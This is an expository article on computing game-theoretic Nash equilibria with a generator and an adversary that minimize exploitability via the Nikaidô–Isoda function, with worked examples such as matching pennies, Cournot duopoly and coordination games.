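# Computing game equilibria with a generator and an adversary

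## Games, best responses and equilibria

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategy for every player from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Economists use equilibria to predict how bidders, firms and governments will act. One way to compute an equilibrium is to train a generator and an adversary against each other. The generator proposes a strategy for every player, and the adversary finds the change of strategy that would gain each player the most. Training reduces the total gain from these changes. When no player can gain from a change, the proposed strategies form an equilibrium.

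### The parts of a game

The simplest kind of game has finitely many players, each with a finite set of actions. All the players choose at once, without seeing the others' choices. For every combination of actions, the rules give each player a payoff, a number that the player wants to maximize. Game theorists call this a game in normal form. A table can represent a two-player game, with one player choosing the row and the other the column.

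Players may also choose their actions at random. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions. A player who uses one aims for the highest expected payoff, which is the average of the payoffs weighted by the probability of each combination of actions. A profile x consists of one strategy for every player, where xᵢ is player i's strategy, x₋ᵢ is everyone else's strategies, and uᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) is player i's expected payoff. A best response for player i is a strategy yᵢ that maximizes uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) with x₋ᵢ fixed. The profile x is a Nash equilibrium if every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, meaning that uᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative yᵢ.

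In a finite game, best responses are easy to find. The expected payoff of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the expected payoffs of its actions, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Some single action is therefore always a best response, and a player can find one by computing the expected payoff of each action and choosing the highest. This also makes it quick to check from the payoff table whether a given profile is an equilibrium, but finding an equilibrium is harder.

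Games also differ in how far the players' interests conflict. In a zero-sum game the payoffs add up to zero in every outcome, so with two players, whatever one wins the other loses. A general-sum game has no such restriction. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou give the prisoner's dilemma as an example in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*. Both players get 0 if both cooperate and −4 if both defect, but a player who defects alone gets 1 and leaves the other with −5. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect. This outcome is stable because neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, but both would be better off if both cooperated.

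The other example is the game of chicken, where each player either gives way or dares. If both give way, they get 0 each; if one dares, the daring player gets 1 and the other −5; if both dare, each gets −10. There are two equilibria in which exactly one player dares, and a third in which each player gives way with probability 5/6 and has an expected payoff of −5/6. The players' payoffs differ greatly across the three. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player has the same expected payoff in every equilibrium, as Nash (1950) pointed out in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*. In a general-sum game, a method that only guarantees finding some equilibrium does not determine which one, and Daskalakis and colleagues note that requiring the one with the highest total payoff makes the problem NP-complete.

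### Matching pennies

Matching pennies is about the smallest game with an interesting equilibrium. Two players each put down a coin, heads or tails up. Player 1 wins a point from player 2 if the coins match and loses a point to player 2 if they differ. A penalty kick in football has the same structure, with the goalkeeper trying to dive to the side the kicker chooses. No pair of definite actions is an equilibrium, because the loser would do better by turning their coin over.

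Each player has only two actions, so a single number describes a mixed strategy. Let player 1 pick a number *p* between −1 and 1 and play heads with probability (1 + *p*)/2. Let player 2 do the same with *q*. Then *p* = 1 means always heads, *p* = −1 always tails, *p* = 0 a fair coin, and *p* = 0.6 heads four times in five. The coins match with probability

(1 + *p*)(1 + *q*)/4 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)/4 = (1 + *pq*)/2,

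and they differ with probability (1 − *pq*)/2. Player 1's expected payoff is the difference between the two, which is *pq*, and player 2's is −*pq*.

Player 1's best response is *p* = 1 if *q* is positive and *p* = −1 if *q* is negative; if *q* is zero, every *p* earns the same. Player 2's best response is *q* = −1 if *p* is positive and *q* = 1 if *p* is negative. An equilibrium cannot have a positive *q*, because player 1 would then choose *p* = 1 and player 2 would respond with *q* = −1. A negative *q* fails in the same way, so *q* must be 0. Then *p* must also be 0, since otherwise player 2 would move away from *q* = 0. The only equilibrium is therefore (0, 0), where each player flips a fair coin.

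At the profile (0.6, 0.2), player 1 expects 0.12 and could get 0.2 by switching to *p* = 1, a gain of 0.08. Player 2 expects −0.12 and could get 0.6 by switching to *q* = −1, a gain of 0.72. An adversary should output these two switches. The sum of the two gains is called the exploitability, and the generator has to reduce it to zero.

We can also treat *p* and *q* as the actions themselves, in a game where each player chooses a number between −1 and 1. Matching pennies then becomes a simple example of a game with continuous actions, such as prices or quantities. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) uses the same product payoff, which has a single equilibrium at the origin, to show how simple training methods fail.

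### Why equilibria are hard to compute

Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies. In his terms, one profile "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first is a best response to the other players' strategies in the second, and an equilibrium is a profile that counters itself. The proof applies a theorem of Kakutani to the map that takes each profile to the set of profiles countering it. By the theorem, a map of this sort must have a fixed point, which here is a profile that belongs to its own image and is therefore an equilibrium.

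The theorem does not give the location of the fixed point, and applying the best-response map repeatedly fails to find it even in matching pennies. Starting from (0.6, 0.2), the map gives (1, −1), then (−1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1) again. The players cycle through the four corners of the square and never come near the equilibrium at its centre.

Linear programming can find an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game efficiently. No efficient method is known for games in general, and there is strong evidence that none exists. Complexity theorists classify the general problem using PPAD, a class of problems whose solutions are guaranteed to exist by a particular kind of argument. NP-completeness does not fit because problems such as satisfying a long list of logical conditions are hard due to the possibility that no solution exists, whereas an equilibrium always exists.

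The model problem of PPAD involves an enormous set of points joined by one-way arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out of it. The arrows therefore form separate paths and loops. You are given a point where a path begins and a small program that returns, for any point, the point before it and the point after it. The path must end somewhere, so an end exists, and the task is to find one. If strings of 100 bits label the points, there are about 10³⁰ of them. Following the path will reach its end, but this may take hopelessly long, and nobody knows a substantially faster method that works for every such program.

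In the journal version of their paper, Daskalakis and colleagues (2009) proved that computing a Nash equilibrium of a three-player game, even approximately, is as hard as any problem in PPAD. Chen and Deng extended the result to two players. The proof uses the same idea as *p* and *q* in matching pennies, that the mixed strategy of a player with two actions is a single real number. The strategies of three such players represent a point in a cube. Additional players, with payoffs chosen so that their best responses carry out arithmetic, compute a function of that point, and the game is in equilibrium only if the function maps the point approximately to itself. A fast method for all games would therefore find approximate fixed points of any function of this kind.

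This is weaker than a proof of impossibility. If P equals NP, then PPAD is easy too, and PPAD could be easy even if P and NP differ. Daskalakis and colleagues say that confidence in its hardness is therefore necessarily a little lower than for NP-complete problems. But the result has stood for nearly two decades, and it also matters for economics. They argue that if a laptop can't find an equilibrium, the market probably can't either.

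With three or more players, the equilibrium probabilities may be irrational numbers, so algorithms usually compute an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) recounts that finding an exact equilibrium for three players belongs to another complexity class, FIXP. A looser concept of equilibrium is not always easier to compute. In a correlated equilibrium, players may coordinate their random choices. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) proves that even an approximate one is PPAD-complete to compute in polytope games, where each player picks a point from a flat-sided region, although economists have long considered correlated equilibrium more tractable than Nash equilibrium.

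PPAD-hardness is a worst-case result. A proof shows that some games in a class are hard, and the games it constructs may not resemble any that people want to solve. Several broad classes have efficient methods. *Exploitability Minimization in Games and Beyond* (Goktas and Greenwald, 2022) mentions potential games, in which a single function tracks every player's incentives, and monotone games, which satisfy a condition akin to convexity. Outside those classes, methods without good guarantees often work. For example, the Lemke–Howson algorithm for two-player games, which dates from the 1960s, appears to be fast in practice.

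Many users also repeatedly solve games from one family. Goktas, Parkes and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Adversarial Equilibrium Solvers*, give the example of a cloud-computing platform that must find a new equilibrium each time customers request resources. Such a user needs a solver that is accurate on average over the games that turn up, and what the solver learns from one game may carry over to the next. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Right Solver at the Right Time*, give recent evidence that it does. They trained one model to choose a starting profile for an unseen two-player game and another to switch between standard solving methods during the computation. They scored each run by its average exploitability over a fixed amount of computation. Compared with an earlier learned starting point and a single fixed method, the combination cut that average by 43.8% on games with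 three actions per player, 26.5% with four and 32.6% with five. These are tiny games with randomly generated payoffs, and the gain is in speed, so we can infer little from the result about large games.

The optimistic argument is limited because PPAD-completeness also holds for classes that economists care about, including competitive markets and several forms of auction. We therefore cannot dismiss the hard cases as artefacts of the proof. A user has to run the method and measure the exploitability of its output to find out whether the particular markets or auctions they draw are among the hard ones.

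### The comparison with generative adversarial networks

The idea of training a generator against an opponent comes from generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014 as a way to produce realistic images and other data. A GAN's generator turns random numbers into samples, and a second network, the discriminator, classifies each sample in a mixture of real and generated ones as real or fake. Each network's training signal comes from the other's mistakes. *Double Oracle Neural Architecture Search for Game Theoretic Deep Learning Models* (2024) describes this as a game in which the two networks are the players and a setting of a network's parameters is a strategy. An equilibrium solver also trains two models with opposed objectives, but its generator outputs a profile. Its adversary, which several papers still call a "discriminator", outputs a deviation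 for each player and is scored by the total payoff those deviations would gain. The solver therefore needs no examples of correct answers, which would be hard to collect because each one is a solved game. The contest between generator and adversary is zero-sum even when the game they are solving is not.

### How the method developed

The objective is much older than the networks. Nikaidô and Isoda (1955), in *Note on non-cooperative convex game*, introduced the function now named after them. It compares two profiles by adding up what each player would gain by switching alone from their strategy in the first to their strategy in the second. They used it to analyse equilibria, and Martin and Sandholm trace its use in searching for them back to 1970. For decades, that work was mostly done in mathematical optimisation.

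Learning researchers took up the idea in the 2010s. In *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent*, Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues (2019) improved a player's policy against a worst-case opponent. They proved that exploitability then tends to zero in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information, such as simple poker. Their method has to compute a best response at every step, which takes a lot of computation or is impossible in many larger games. In 2022 Goktas and Greenwald rewrote the search as a min-max problem, in which one set of variables is chosen to minimize the total gain from deviating and another to maximize it. Their method doesn't need an exact best response before each step, and they proved how fast it converges for some classes of games.

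Two papers from early 2023 used learned models for the generator, the adversary or both. Martin and Sandholm trained a function that takes a strategy profile and returns a best response for each player. Goktas, Parkes and colleagues posted *Generative Adversarial Equilibrium Solvers* in February 2023 and published it at ICLR in 2024. Their generator takes a description of a game and returns a strategy profile, so one trained network serves a whole family of games.

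*On the Sampling-based Computation of Nash Equilibria under Uncertainty* (2025) applies the Nikaidô–Isoda function to games whose payoffs depend on chance. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) bounds the average smoothed exploitability of a learned equilibrium policy when the payoffs are estimated from data. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) returns to exact best responses and tests them on three-player Kuhn poker, a miniature poker in which each player gets one card. A good exact solver had solved the version with a four-card deck in 1.1 seconds but failed on the five-card version after eight hours. On the five-card game, Ganzfried's method reached a profile from which no player could gain more than 0.0016 by deviating. The method has no worst-case guarantee,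 and two older methods were well ahead of it in the early iterations.

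## Turning the search for an equilibrium into a min-max problem

A profile either is an equilibrium or is not, but training needs a measure of how far a profile falls short, so that small improvements count as progress. Most equilibrium solvers of this kind use the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone.

### Regret and exploitability

Let *a* be the profile that the generator proposes, and let *b* be a second profile containing one alternative strategy for each player. Player *i*'s regret is the amount that player would gain by switching from *a*ᵢ to *b*ᵢ while everyone else keeps to *a*. It equals *u*ᵢ(*b*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ) − *u*ᵢ(*a*), and it is negative if the switch would leave the player worse off. The cumulative regret is the sum over the players:

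ψ(*a*, *b*) = Σᵢ [*u*ᵢ(*b*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ) − *u*ᵢ(*a*)].

Each term of ψ changes only one player's strategy, so ψ is not the gain from everybody moving to *b* together. In the prisoner's dilemma, let *a* be the profile where both players cooperate and *b* the one where both defect. Either player would raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting alone, so ψ(*a*, *b*) = 2. If both defected, each payoff would drop to −4.

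Exploitability replaces the arbitrary alternative with the best one for each player:

φ(*a*) = Σᵢ max over *b*ᵢ of [*u*ᵢ(*b*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ) − *u*ᵢ(*a*)].

The maxima exist in every finite game. They also exist with continuous actions if the payoffs are continuous and each player's set of actions is closed and bounded. Without bounds, the maxima may not exist. In matching pennies, for example, if both players could pick any real number, each player's payoff would have no upper limit whenever the other's number was not zero, so exploitability would be infinite unless both numbers were zero.

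Goktas and Greenwald state the two facts that make φ a suitable objective. It is never negative, because each player can keep their current strategy and gain zero, so no player's maximum gain is below zero. It is zero exactly at an equilibrium, because a sum of non-negative terms is zero only if every term is, and a zero term means that the player has no profitable deviation. Unlike in ψ, one player's gain cannot cancel another's loss.

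The target value is therefore known in advance, which is unusual for a training objective. By Nash's theorem, every finite game has a profile with φ = 0. If an exact computation gives φ(*a*) = 0.01, then no player can gain more than 0.01 at *a*, and we know this without knowing where the equilibria are. *Infinite Horizon Markov Economies* (Goktas, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "merit function" for a function like this, whose lowest points are the solutions of the original problem.

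### One maximum instead of many

The definition of φ contains a separate maximization for each player. Goktas and Greenwald's reformulation rests on the observation that a single maximization over the whole profile *b* gives the same number:

φ(*a*) = max over *b* of ψ(*a*, *b*).

To prove this, hold *a* fixed. The *i*-th term of ψ then depends only on *b*ᵢ. For any *b*, each term is at most that player's maximum, so ψ(*a*, *b*) ≤ φ(*a*). Let *b*\* be a profile in which every player's strategy is a best response to *a*. All the terms then reach their maximums simultaneously, so ψ(*a*, *b*\*) = φ(*a*). This argument assumes that any deviation for one player can be combined with any deviation for another, so it needs more care when the players limit each other's choices.

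Minimizing exploitability is therefore a min-max problem:

min over *a* of φ(*a*) = min over *a*, max over *b* of ψ(*a*, *b*).

The generator controls *a* and the adversary controls *b*. This formulation is easier to work with than the original definition because ψ contains no maximization. It is a sum of payoffs at given strategies. If the payoffs are differentiable, so is ψ, and a program can use its gradients to improve *a* and *b* a little at a time. If the adversary is imperfect, ψ(*a*, *b*) can only underestimate φ(*a*).

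Martin and Sandholm describe the result as a two-player zero-sum "meta-game" on top of the original game. The construction works for any number of players with any mixture of interests. Linear programming can efficiently solve two-player zero-sum games with finitely many actions, but the meta-game can be harder. Efficient methods also need ψ to be concave in *b*, which the adversary chooses to maximize ψ, and convex in *a*, which the generator chooses to minimize it. ψ is usually concave in *b*, because *b*ᵢ enters only player *i*'s own payoff, and that payoff is linear in a mixed strategy. But ψ need not be convex in *a*, and this is where the difficulty of computing equilibria reappears.

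### The surface for matching pennies

In matching pennies the generator proposes (*p*, *q*) and the adversary proposes (*p*′, *q*′). Player 1's regret is *p*′*q* − *pq* and player 2's is −*pq*′ + *pq*. The *pq* terms cancel, leaving

ψ = *p*′*q* − *pq*′.

The adversary makes this as large as possible by giving *p*′ the sign of *q*, giving *q*′ the opposite sign to *p*, and setting both to their limits of 1 or −1. Hence

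φ(*p*, *q*) = |*p*| + |*q*|.

At (0.4, 0.2) the exploitability is 0.6, and the deviations *p*′ = 1 and *q*′ = −1 attain it. Player 1's payoff rises from 0.08 to 0.2, a gain of 0.12, and player 2's rises from −0.08 to 0.4, a gain of 0.48. If the adversary had only reached *p*′ = 0.5 and *q*′ = −0.5, the estimated exploitability would be 0.3, half the true value.

In a two-player zero-sum game, φ is also called the "duality gap". It is the most player 1 could earn against player 2's strategy, minus the least player 1 could earn with their own strategy if player 2 could reply with any strategy. At (0.4, 0.2) these amounts are 0.2 and −0.4, so the gap is 0.6. At an equilibrium the two amounts are equal, and that amount is the value of the game, which is zero here.

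Plotted over the square of possible profiles, φ is an upside-down pyramid with its tip at the origin. Each fixed choice of corner deviations gives a plane, for example *p* + *q* for *p*′ = 1 and *q*′ = −1, and φ is the highest of the four planes at each point. The pyramid has creases where *p* or *q* is zero, because a best response flips there from one end of its range to the other. So φ has no gradient at the tip, which is the equilibrium the generator should reach. This is common, because when a player randomizes at an equilibrium, all the actions in the mix must be equally good, so best responses tie there. *A Regularized Nikaido-Isoda Function Approach to Multi-Leader-Follower Games* (2026) uses the usual remedy, a penalty on the distance between *a* and *b*, which makes the function differentiable when each player's own problem is convex.

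### When exploitability is convex

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Every local minimum of such a function is also a global minimum, so a method that keeps going downhill with suitable steps will reach one.

Exploitability φ is convex whenever ψ(*a*, *b*) is convex in *a* for every fixed *b*. If *c* lies on the line segment between two profiles and *b*\* are the best deviations at *c*, then φ(*c*) = ψ(*c*, *b*\*). By convexity, φ(*c*) is at most the value at *c* of the straight line between the values of ψ(·, *b*\*) at the two profiles, and those values are at most φ at the same profiles.

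ψ is the sum of the payoffs after the deviations, Σᵢ *u*ᵢ(*b*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ), minus the total payoff at *a*, Σᵢ *u*ᵢ(*a*). In a finite two-player game the payoffs after the deviations are linear in *a*, so any curvature of ψ in *a* comes from the total payoff. If the game is also zero-sum, the total payoff is zero and φ is convex. φ is also convex in two-player zero-sum games with continuous actions if each player's payoff is concave in their own action. Each player's payoff is then convex in the other player's action, because it is minus the other player's payoff.

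A game can qualify without being zero-sum. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, the players' total payoff is 0 if neither defects and falls by 4 for each defector, so it is linear. Defecting gains a player 1 whatever the other does, so if the players defect with probabilities *x* and *y*, exploitability is (1 − *x*) + (1 − *y*). Its graph is a plane whose lowest point is the equilibrium, where both defect.

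Goktas and Greenwald's list of games with convex-concave ψ also includes Cournot oligopoly, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms produce *a*₁ and *a*₂, each between 0 and 1, at no cost, and the price is 1 − *a*₁ − *a*₂. Firm 1's best response is (1 − *a*₂)/2, and the profit it gives up by producing something else is the square of the difference. Exploitability is therefore

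φ = (*a*₁ − (1 − *a*₂)/2)² + (*a*₂ − (1 − *a*₁)/2)².

This is a bowl with its minimum at *a*₁ = *a*₂ = 1/3. It is smooth, unlike the pyramid for matching pennies, because a firm's best response changes gradually with its rival's output.

With more than two players, Martin and Sandholm prove convexity for constant-sum polymatrix games. In a polymatrix game, every player plays a separate two-player game against each of the others, uses the same strategy in all of them and receives the sum of the payoffs. If the total over all players is constant, it does not affect convexity. The remaining term for each player is a maximum of functions that are linear in the others' strategies, which is convex. They borrow an example from Cai and Daskalakis in which gold miners split their gold among wagons on different routes, while thieves who control some of the routes try to seize it.

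Many monotone games belong on the list too. In a monotone game, when the players move from one profile to another, the slopes of their payoffs in their own actions change, taken together, against the direction of the move. Not every monotone game has a ψ that is convex in *a*. Suppose two players choose numbers between −1 and 1, and player *i* receives 0.8*a*₁*a*₂ − *a*ᵢ²/2. This game is monotone, but ψ contains the terms *a*₁²/2 + *a*₂²/2 − 1.6*a*₁*a*₂, which curve downwards when the two numbers rise together. The exploitability φ is still convex, since it equals half of (*a*₁ − 0.8*a*₂)² + (*a*₂ − 0.8*a*₁)². A method that computes exact best responses and descends φ therefore solves a convex problem here, but a method that moves *a* and *b* together on ψ can't rely on guarantees for convex-concave problems.

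### A hump between equilibria

If the exploitability φ is convex, every profile on the line segment between two equilibria has exploitability of at most zero, so it is also an equilibrium. Many games have two or more isolated equilibria, so their exploitability cannot be convex. The game of chicken, which has three equilibria, is an example.

The simplest case is a coordination game in which two players each choose between two actions, and both get 1 if they choose the same one and 0 otherwise. Suppose each of them plays the first action with probability *t*, where *t* is at most 1/2. They match with probability *t*² + (1 − *t*)². The best response is to play the second action always, which matches with probability 1 − *t*. Each player's gain is the difference, *t*(1 − 2*t*), so

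φ = 2*t*(1 − 2*t*).

φ is zero at *t* = 0, where both players always play the second action, and at *t* = 1/2, where both toss a fair coin. Between these equilibria it rises to 0.25 at *t* = 1/4. The starting point therefore determines which equilibrium is found, since downhill steps from *t* = 0.2 lead to the first and steps from *t* = 0.3 lead to the second. φ does not distinguish them, although each player gets 1 at the first and 1/2 at the second.

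The top of the hump is a stationary point. If the players use different probabilities *s* and *t*, both at most 1/2, exploitability is *s* + *t* − 4*st*, and its slope is zero in every direction at *s* = *t* = 1/4. Exploitability falls if the two probabilities move together and rises if they move apart, so the point is a saddle. A method guaranteed to reach a stationary point could in principle stop there, where each player could still gain 0.125. Outside the convex case, Goktas and Greenwald nevertheless settle for stationary points, because finding the global solution of such min-max problems is NP-hard in general.

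The lack of convexity also makes the order of moves matter. Suppose that in the coordination game the adversary had to commit to deviations *s*′ and *t*′, as probabilities of the first action, before the generator chose a profile. If both players always choose the first action, ψ is *s*′ + *t*′ − 2, and if both always choose the second, ψ is −*s*′ − *t*′. These add up to −2, so at least one is −1 or lower, and the generator can choose that profile. When the adversary moves second, the generator cannot get ψ below zero. In matching pennies the result is zero in either order, but in the coordination game the adversary has to be able to revise its deviations whenever the profile changes.

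Two broader claims about convexity fail on this example. The introduction to Goktas and Greenwald's paper includes potential games among those with convex-concave cumulative regret, although their later list omits them. The coordination game is a potential game, because the players' common payoff serves as the potential, yet its ψ is not convex in *a*. Being zero-sum does not guarantee convexity with three players either. Adding a bank that pays out the winnings and has no choices of its own makes the payoffs sum to zero but leaves exploitability unchanged, including the hump. Martin and Sandholm's theorem does not cover this game because the bank's payoff depends on both players' actions jointly and does not split into separate games with each of them.

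### Competing definitions

Papers on equilibrium computation use the word "exploitability" for several quantities, so numbers from different papers are often not comparable. Goktas and Greenwald use it for the sum of the players' gains, as do Martin and Sandholm. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a widely used software library for game research, calls this sum "NashConv". In two-player constant-sum games, it divides the sum by the number of players and calls the result exploitability. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) and *RSD-Poker* (2026) do the same. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), an attempt to reproduce published results, had to convert between the two conventions because some of the original papers reported the sum and others the average, sometimes in thousandths of a poker blind per hand.

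Other papers use the largest single gain. Ganzfried calls this exploitability and writes Φ for the sum of the gains. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (2023) also uses the largest gain, with the sum as an upper bound. *Tight last-iterate convergence rates for no-regret learning in multi-player games* (2020) calls the sum the "total gap".

The sum has *n* terms, including the largest gain, so it lies between the maximum and *n* times the maximum, and both are zero at exactly the same profiles. The maximum matches the definition of an approximate equilibrium, while the sum can hide how the gains are distributed. In a game with 100 players, a sum of 0.5 could mean that one player can gain 0.5 or that each can gain 0.005. For training, the sum has the advantage that every player's gain contributes to the gradient at every step. In Ganzfried's experiments,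 the sum was the better objective even when the maximum was the measure of success.

Poker research uses another definition, which measures a single strategy in a two-player zero-sum game by how far its worst-case payoff falls below the value of the game. The value of matching pennies is zero, so *p* = 0.4 falls short by 0.4 and *q* = 0.2 by 0.2. These shortfalls have the same sum as the players' gains of 0.12 and 0.48, but the larger shortfall is 0.4 and the larger gain is 0.48.

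| Quantity | At (0.4, 0.2) | Where the quantity appears |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of gains | 0.60 | "exploitability" in Goktas and Greenwald and Martin and Sandholm; "NashConv" in *OpenSpiel* |
| Sum divided by number of players | 0.30 | "exploitability" in *OpenSpiel* and *RSD-Poker* |
| Largest single gain | 0.48 | "exploitability" in Ganzfried |
| Largest shortfall below the game's value | 0.40 | test for an approximate equilibrium in *Approximate exploitability* |

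The name "Nikaidô-Isoda function" is also ambiguous. It usually refers to ψ, the function of two profiles, which some authors also call the Ky Fan function. *Game Theoretic Optimization via Gradient-based Nikaido-Isoda Function* (2019) instead uses it for φ, the function of one profile that remains after each player has optimized.

In online learning, where a player chooses an action in each of many rounds, "cumulative regret" is a sum over rounds for one player, not a sum over players at one profile as in ψ. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) gives the standard version, external regret, which is the difference between what the best fixed action would have earned over all the rounds and what the player earned. Counterfactual regret minimization, the family of algorithms behind many strong poker programs, keeps a table of cumulative regrets in the online-learning sense.

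In a finite two-player zero-sum game, the sum of the players' external regrets over *T* rounds equals *T* times the exploitability of the average profile, because the payoffs they earned cancel. If the regrets are small relative to *T*, the average profile therefore has low exploitability, but the profiles played in individual rounds may not. In matching pennies, for example, the best-response cycle visits each corner of the square once before it repeats. Over those four rounds each player earns zero in total, and no fixed action would have earned more, so both external regrets are zero and the average profile is the equilibrium (0, 0). Yet each of the four profiles has an exploitability of 2, the highest value possible in the game.

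## How the adversary finds its best responses

An adversary that misses a profitable deviation underestimates the exploitability and can also push the generator the wrong way. Suppose that in matching pennies the generator has moved from (0.4, 0.1) to (0.4, −0.1), while the adversary still outputs the old deviations, *p*′ = 1 and *q*′ = −1. Then ψ = *p*′*q* − *pq*′ = 0.3, although the exploitability is 0.5. Lowering *q* further would reduce ψ, so the generator moves *q* away from its equilibrium value of zero.

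A better adversary usually needs more computation, and it runs at every training step. The choice of method depends mostly on whether the game's payoffs fit in a table, have a formula that a program can differentiate, or are available only from a simulator.

### Payoff tables

In a finite game, the adversary can find an exact best response from the payoff table. For two players with 300 actions each, this takes 90,000 multiplications per player, which modern hardware can do almost instantly. The size of the table limits this method, since a game with ten players and ten actions each has ten billion entries for every player.

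The exact best response can jump from one action to another when the profile changes slightly. A softmax response changes smoothly instead, playing each action with a probability proportional to exp(*λu*), where *u* is the action's expected payoff and *λ* is a scale. As *λ* grows, the probability concentrates on the best action. In matching pennies, heads gives player 1 an expected payoff of *q* and tails gives −*q*, so the softmax response is *p*′ = tanh(*λq*), an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. Player 2's response is *q*′ = −tanh(*λp*). At (0.4, 0.2), where the exploitability is 0.6, these responses give ψ = 0.59 with *λ* = 10 and only 0.19 with *λ* = 1.

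A softmax scale that works for two actions can fail for many. Suppose one action has a payoff of 1 and 299 others each have a payoff of 0.9. With a scale of 10, the softmax assigns the best action a probability of less than 1%, because the other actions are so numerous that their combined weight is much larger. With a scale of 100, that probability rises to about 99%.

### Continuous actions with concave payoffs

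When actions are continuous, as prices and quantities can be, a table cannot list them all. If each player's payoff is concave in their own action, a program can search for the best response by increasing the payoff step by step, without getting stuck at a local maximum that is lower than the global one. Sometimes there is a formula for the best response. In the Cournot example, a firm's best response is to produce half of what its rival leaves of the market.

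A player may still have several best responses, or one that jumps when the profile changes slightly, so solvers subtract the distance penalty from the payoff, usually (*α*/2) times the squared distance between the deviation and the current profile. Each player then has exactly one best response, and it changes continuously with the profile. *On the Sampling-based Computation of Nash Equilibria under Uncertainty* minimizes this regularised exploitability, which for concave payoffs is still zero exactly at the equilibria. In matching pennies the penalised responses are *p*′ = *p* + *q*/*α* and *q*′ = *q* − *p*/*α*, as long as both stay between −1 and 1. The regularised exploitability is then (*p*² + *q*²)/(2*α*), which is smooth at the equilibrium, where the original exploitability has a sharp point. Its value no longer measures a gain in payoff. At (0.4, 0.2) with *α* = 1 it is 0.1, although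 the amounts each player could gain by deviating alone add up to 0.6.

This accuracy takes many samples when payoffs depend on chance and the program has to estimate them. The paper's method needs a number of steps proportional to 1/ε to reach a mean squared error of ε in one player's response, and it repeats this for every player each time the generator moves. With a fixed step size, the number of generator steps needed to get within ε of a stationary point grows as 1/ε², and the number of samples grows as 1/ε⁴.

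### One gradient step

Without concavity, finding the global best response can be intractable. In *Game Theoretic Optimization via Gradient-based Nikaido-Isoda Function*, Raghunathan, Cherian and Jha replace it with a single step uphill from the current profile:

*b*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ + *η*∇ᵢ*u*ᵢ(*a*).

The gradient-based Nikaido-Isoda function, *V*(*a*), adds up what each player *i* would gain by deviating alone from the action profile *a* by a step *η*∇ᵢ*u*ᵢ, where ∇ᵢ*u*ᵢ is the gradient of player *i*'s payoff in their own action and *η* is the step size. Let *L* be a bound on how fast the payoff gradients can change. If *η* is at most 1/*L*, each player's gain lies between *η*/2 and 3*η*/2 times the squared length of that player's gradient. So *V* is never negative, and it is zero exactly where every player's own gradient is zero.

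A point where each player's payoff has zero gradient with respect to their own action is an equilibrium if each payoff is concave in that action. Otherwise it may not be. For example, if a player's payoff is the square of the number they choose, the gradient is zero at 0, which is the worst possible choice.

The method assumes that actions are unbounded, in which case ordinary exploitability can be infinite. In unbounded matching pennies, the one-step deviations are *p* + *ηq* and *q* − *ηp*, which give the finite value *V* = *η*(*p*² + *q*²). These deviations equal the penalised best responses for *α* = 1/*η* because the payoffs are linear in each player's own number.

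When the payoffs are quadratic, *V* is convex even if the players' own problems are not. Raghunathan and colleagues tested gradient descent on *V* in several small games. In a two-player game with ten-dimensional actions and payoffs like those of matching pennies, it converged at a geometric rate, while ordinary gradient descent and optimistic mirror descent, which extrapolates from past gradients, both diverged. In a 20-dimensional quadratic game with non-concave payoffs, almost every other method diverged. The other methods used steps 10 to 100 times smaller than those for *V*, which makes their speeds hard to compare but does not explain the divergence. The results also depended on the step length *η*. In a small GAN with a linear generator and discriminator, values of 0.01 or more brought the discriminator quickly to its optimum, but values above 1 made the generator break down.

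### Passing the deviation back to the generator

The generator's loss is ψ(*a*, *b*(*a*)), where *b*(*a*) is the adversary's answer to the profile *a*. A change in *a* affects the loss directly, and it also changes the adversary's answer. By the chain rule, the full gradient is

∂ψ/∂*a* + (∂*b*/∂*a*)ᵀ ∂ψ/∂*b*.

If the adversary has found an exact best response *b* and no bound restricts it, then ψ is at its maximum in *b*, so ∂ψ/∂*b* is zero. The second term then vanishes however strongly *b* depends on the profile, and the program can treat *b* as a constant and differentiate only the payoffs. Economists call this result the envelope theorem.

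Danskin's theorem, which the sampling paper uses, extends the result to responses at the edge of a fixed range of actions if the best response is unique. In matching pennies, *p*′ = 1 is the best response whenever *q* is positive, so a small change in the profile does not change it. Where several responses tie for best, the slope of the exploitability in any direction is the largest slope given by any of them, which produces the creases in the pyramid. The theorem does not apply when one player's choice changes what another is allowed to do, because the edge of the range then moves with the profile.

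The second term matters when the response is poor. In matching pennies at (0.4, 0.2), for example, the one-step adversary with *η* = 0.5 gives *p*′ = 0.5 and *q*′ = 0. If these deviations are held fixed, the slope of ψ is −*q*′ = 0 in *p* and *p*′ = 0.5 in *q*, so the generator would lower *q* and leave *p* unchanged, although *p* is further from its equilibrium value. The full gradient is that of 0.5(*p*² + *q*²), which is (0.4, 0.2), so a step against it moves straight toward the equilibrium.

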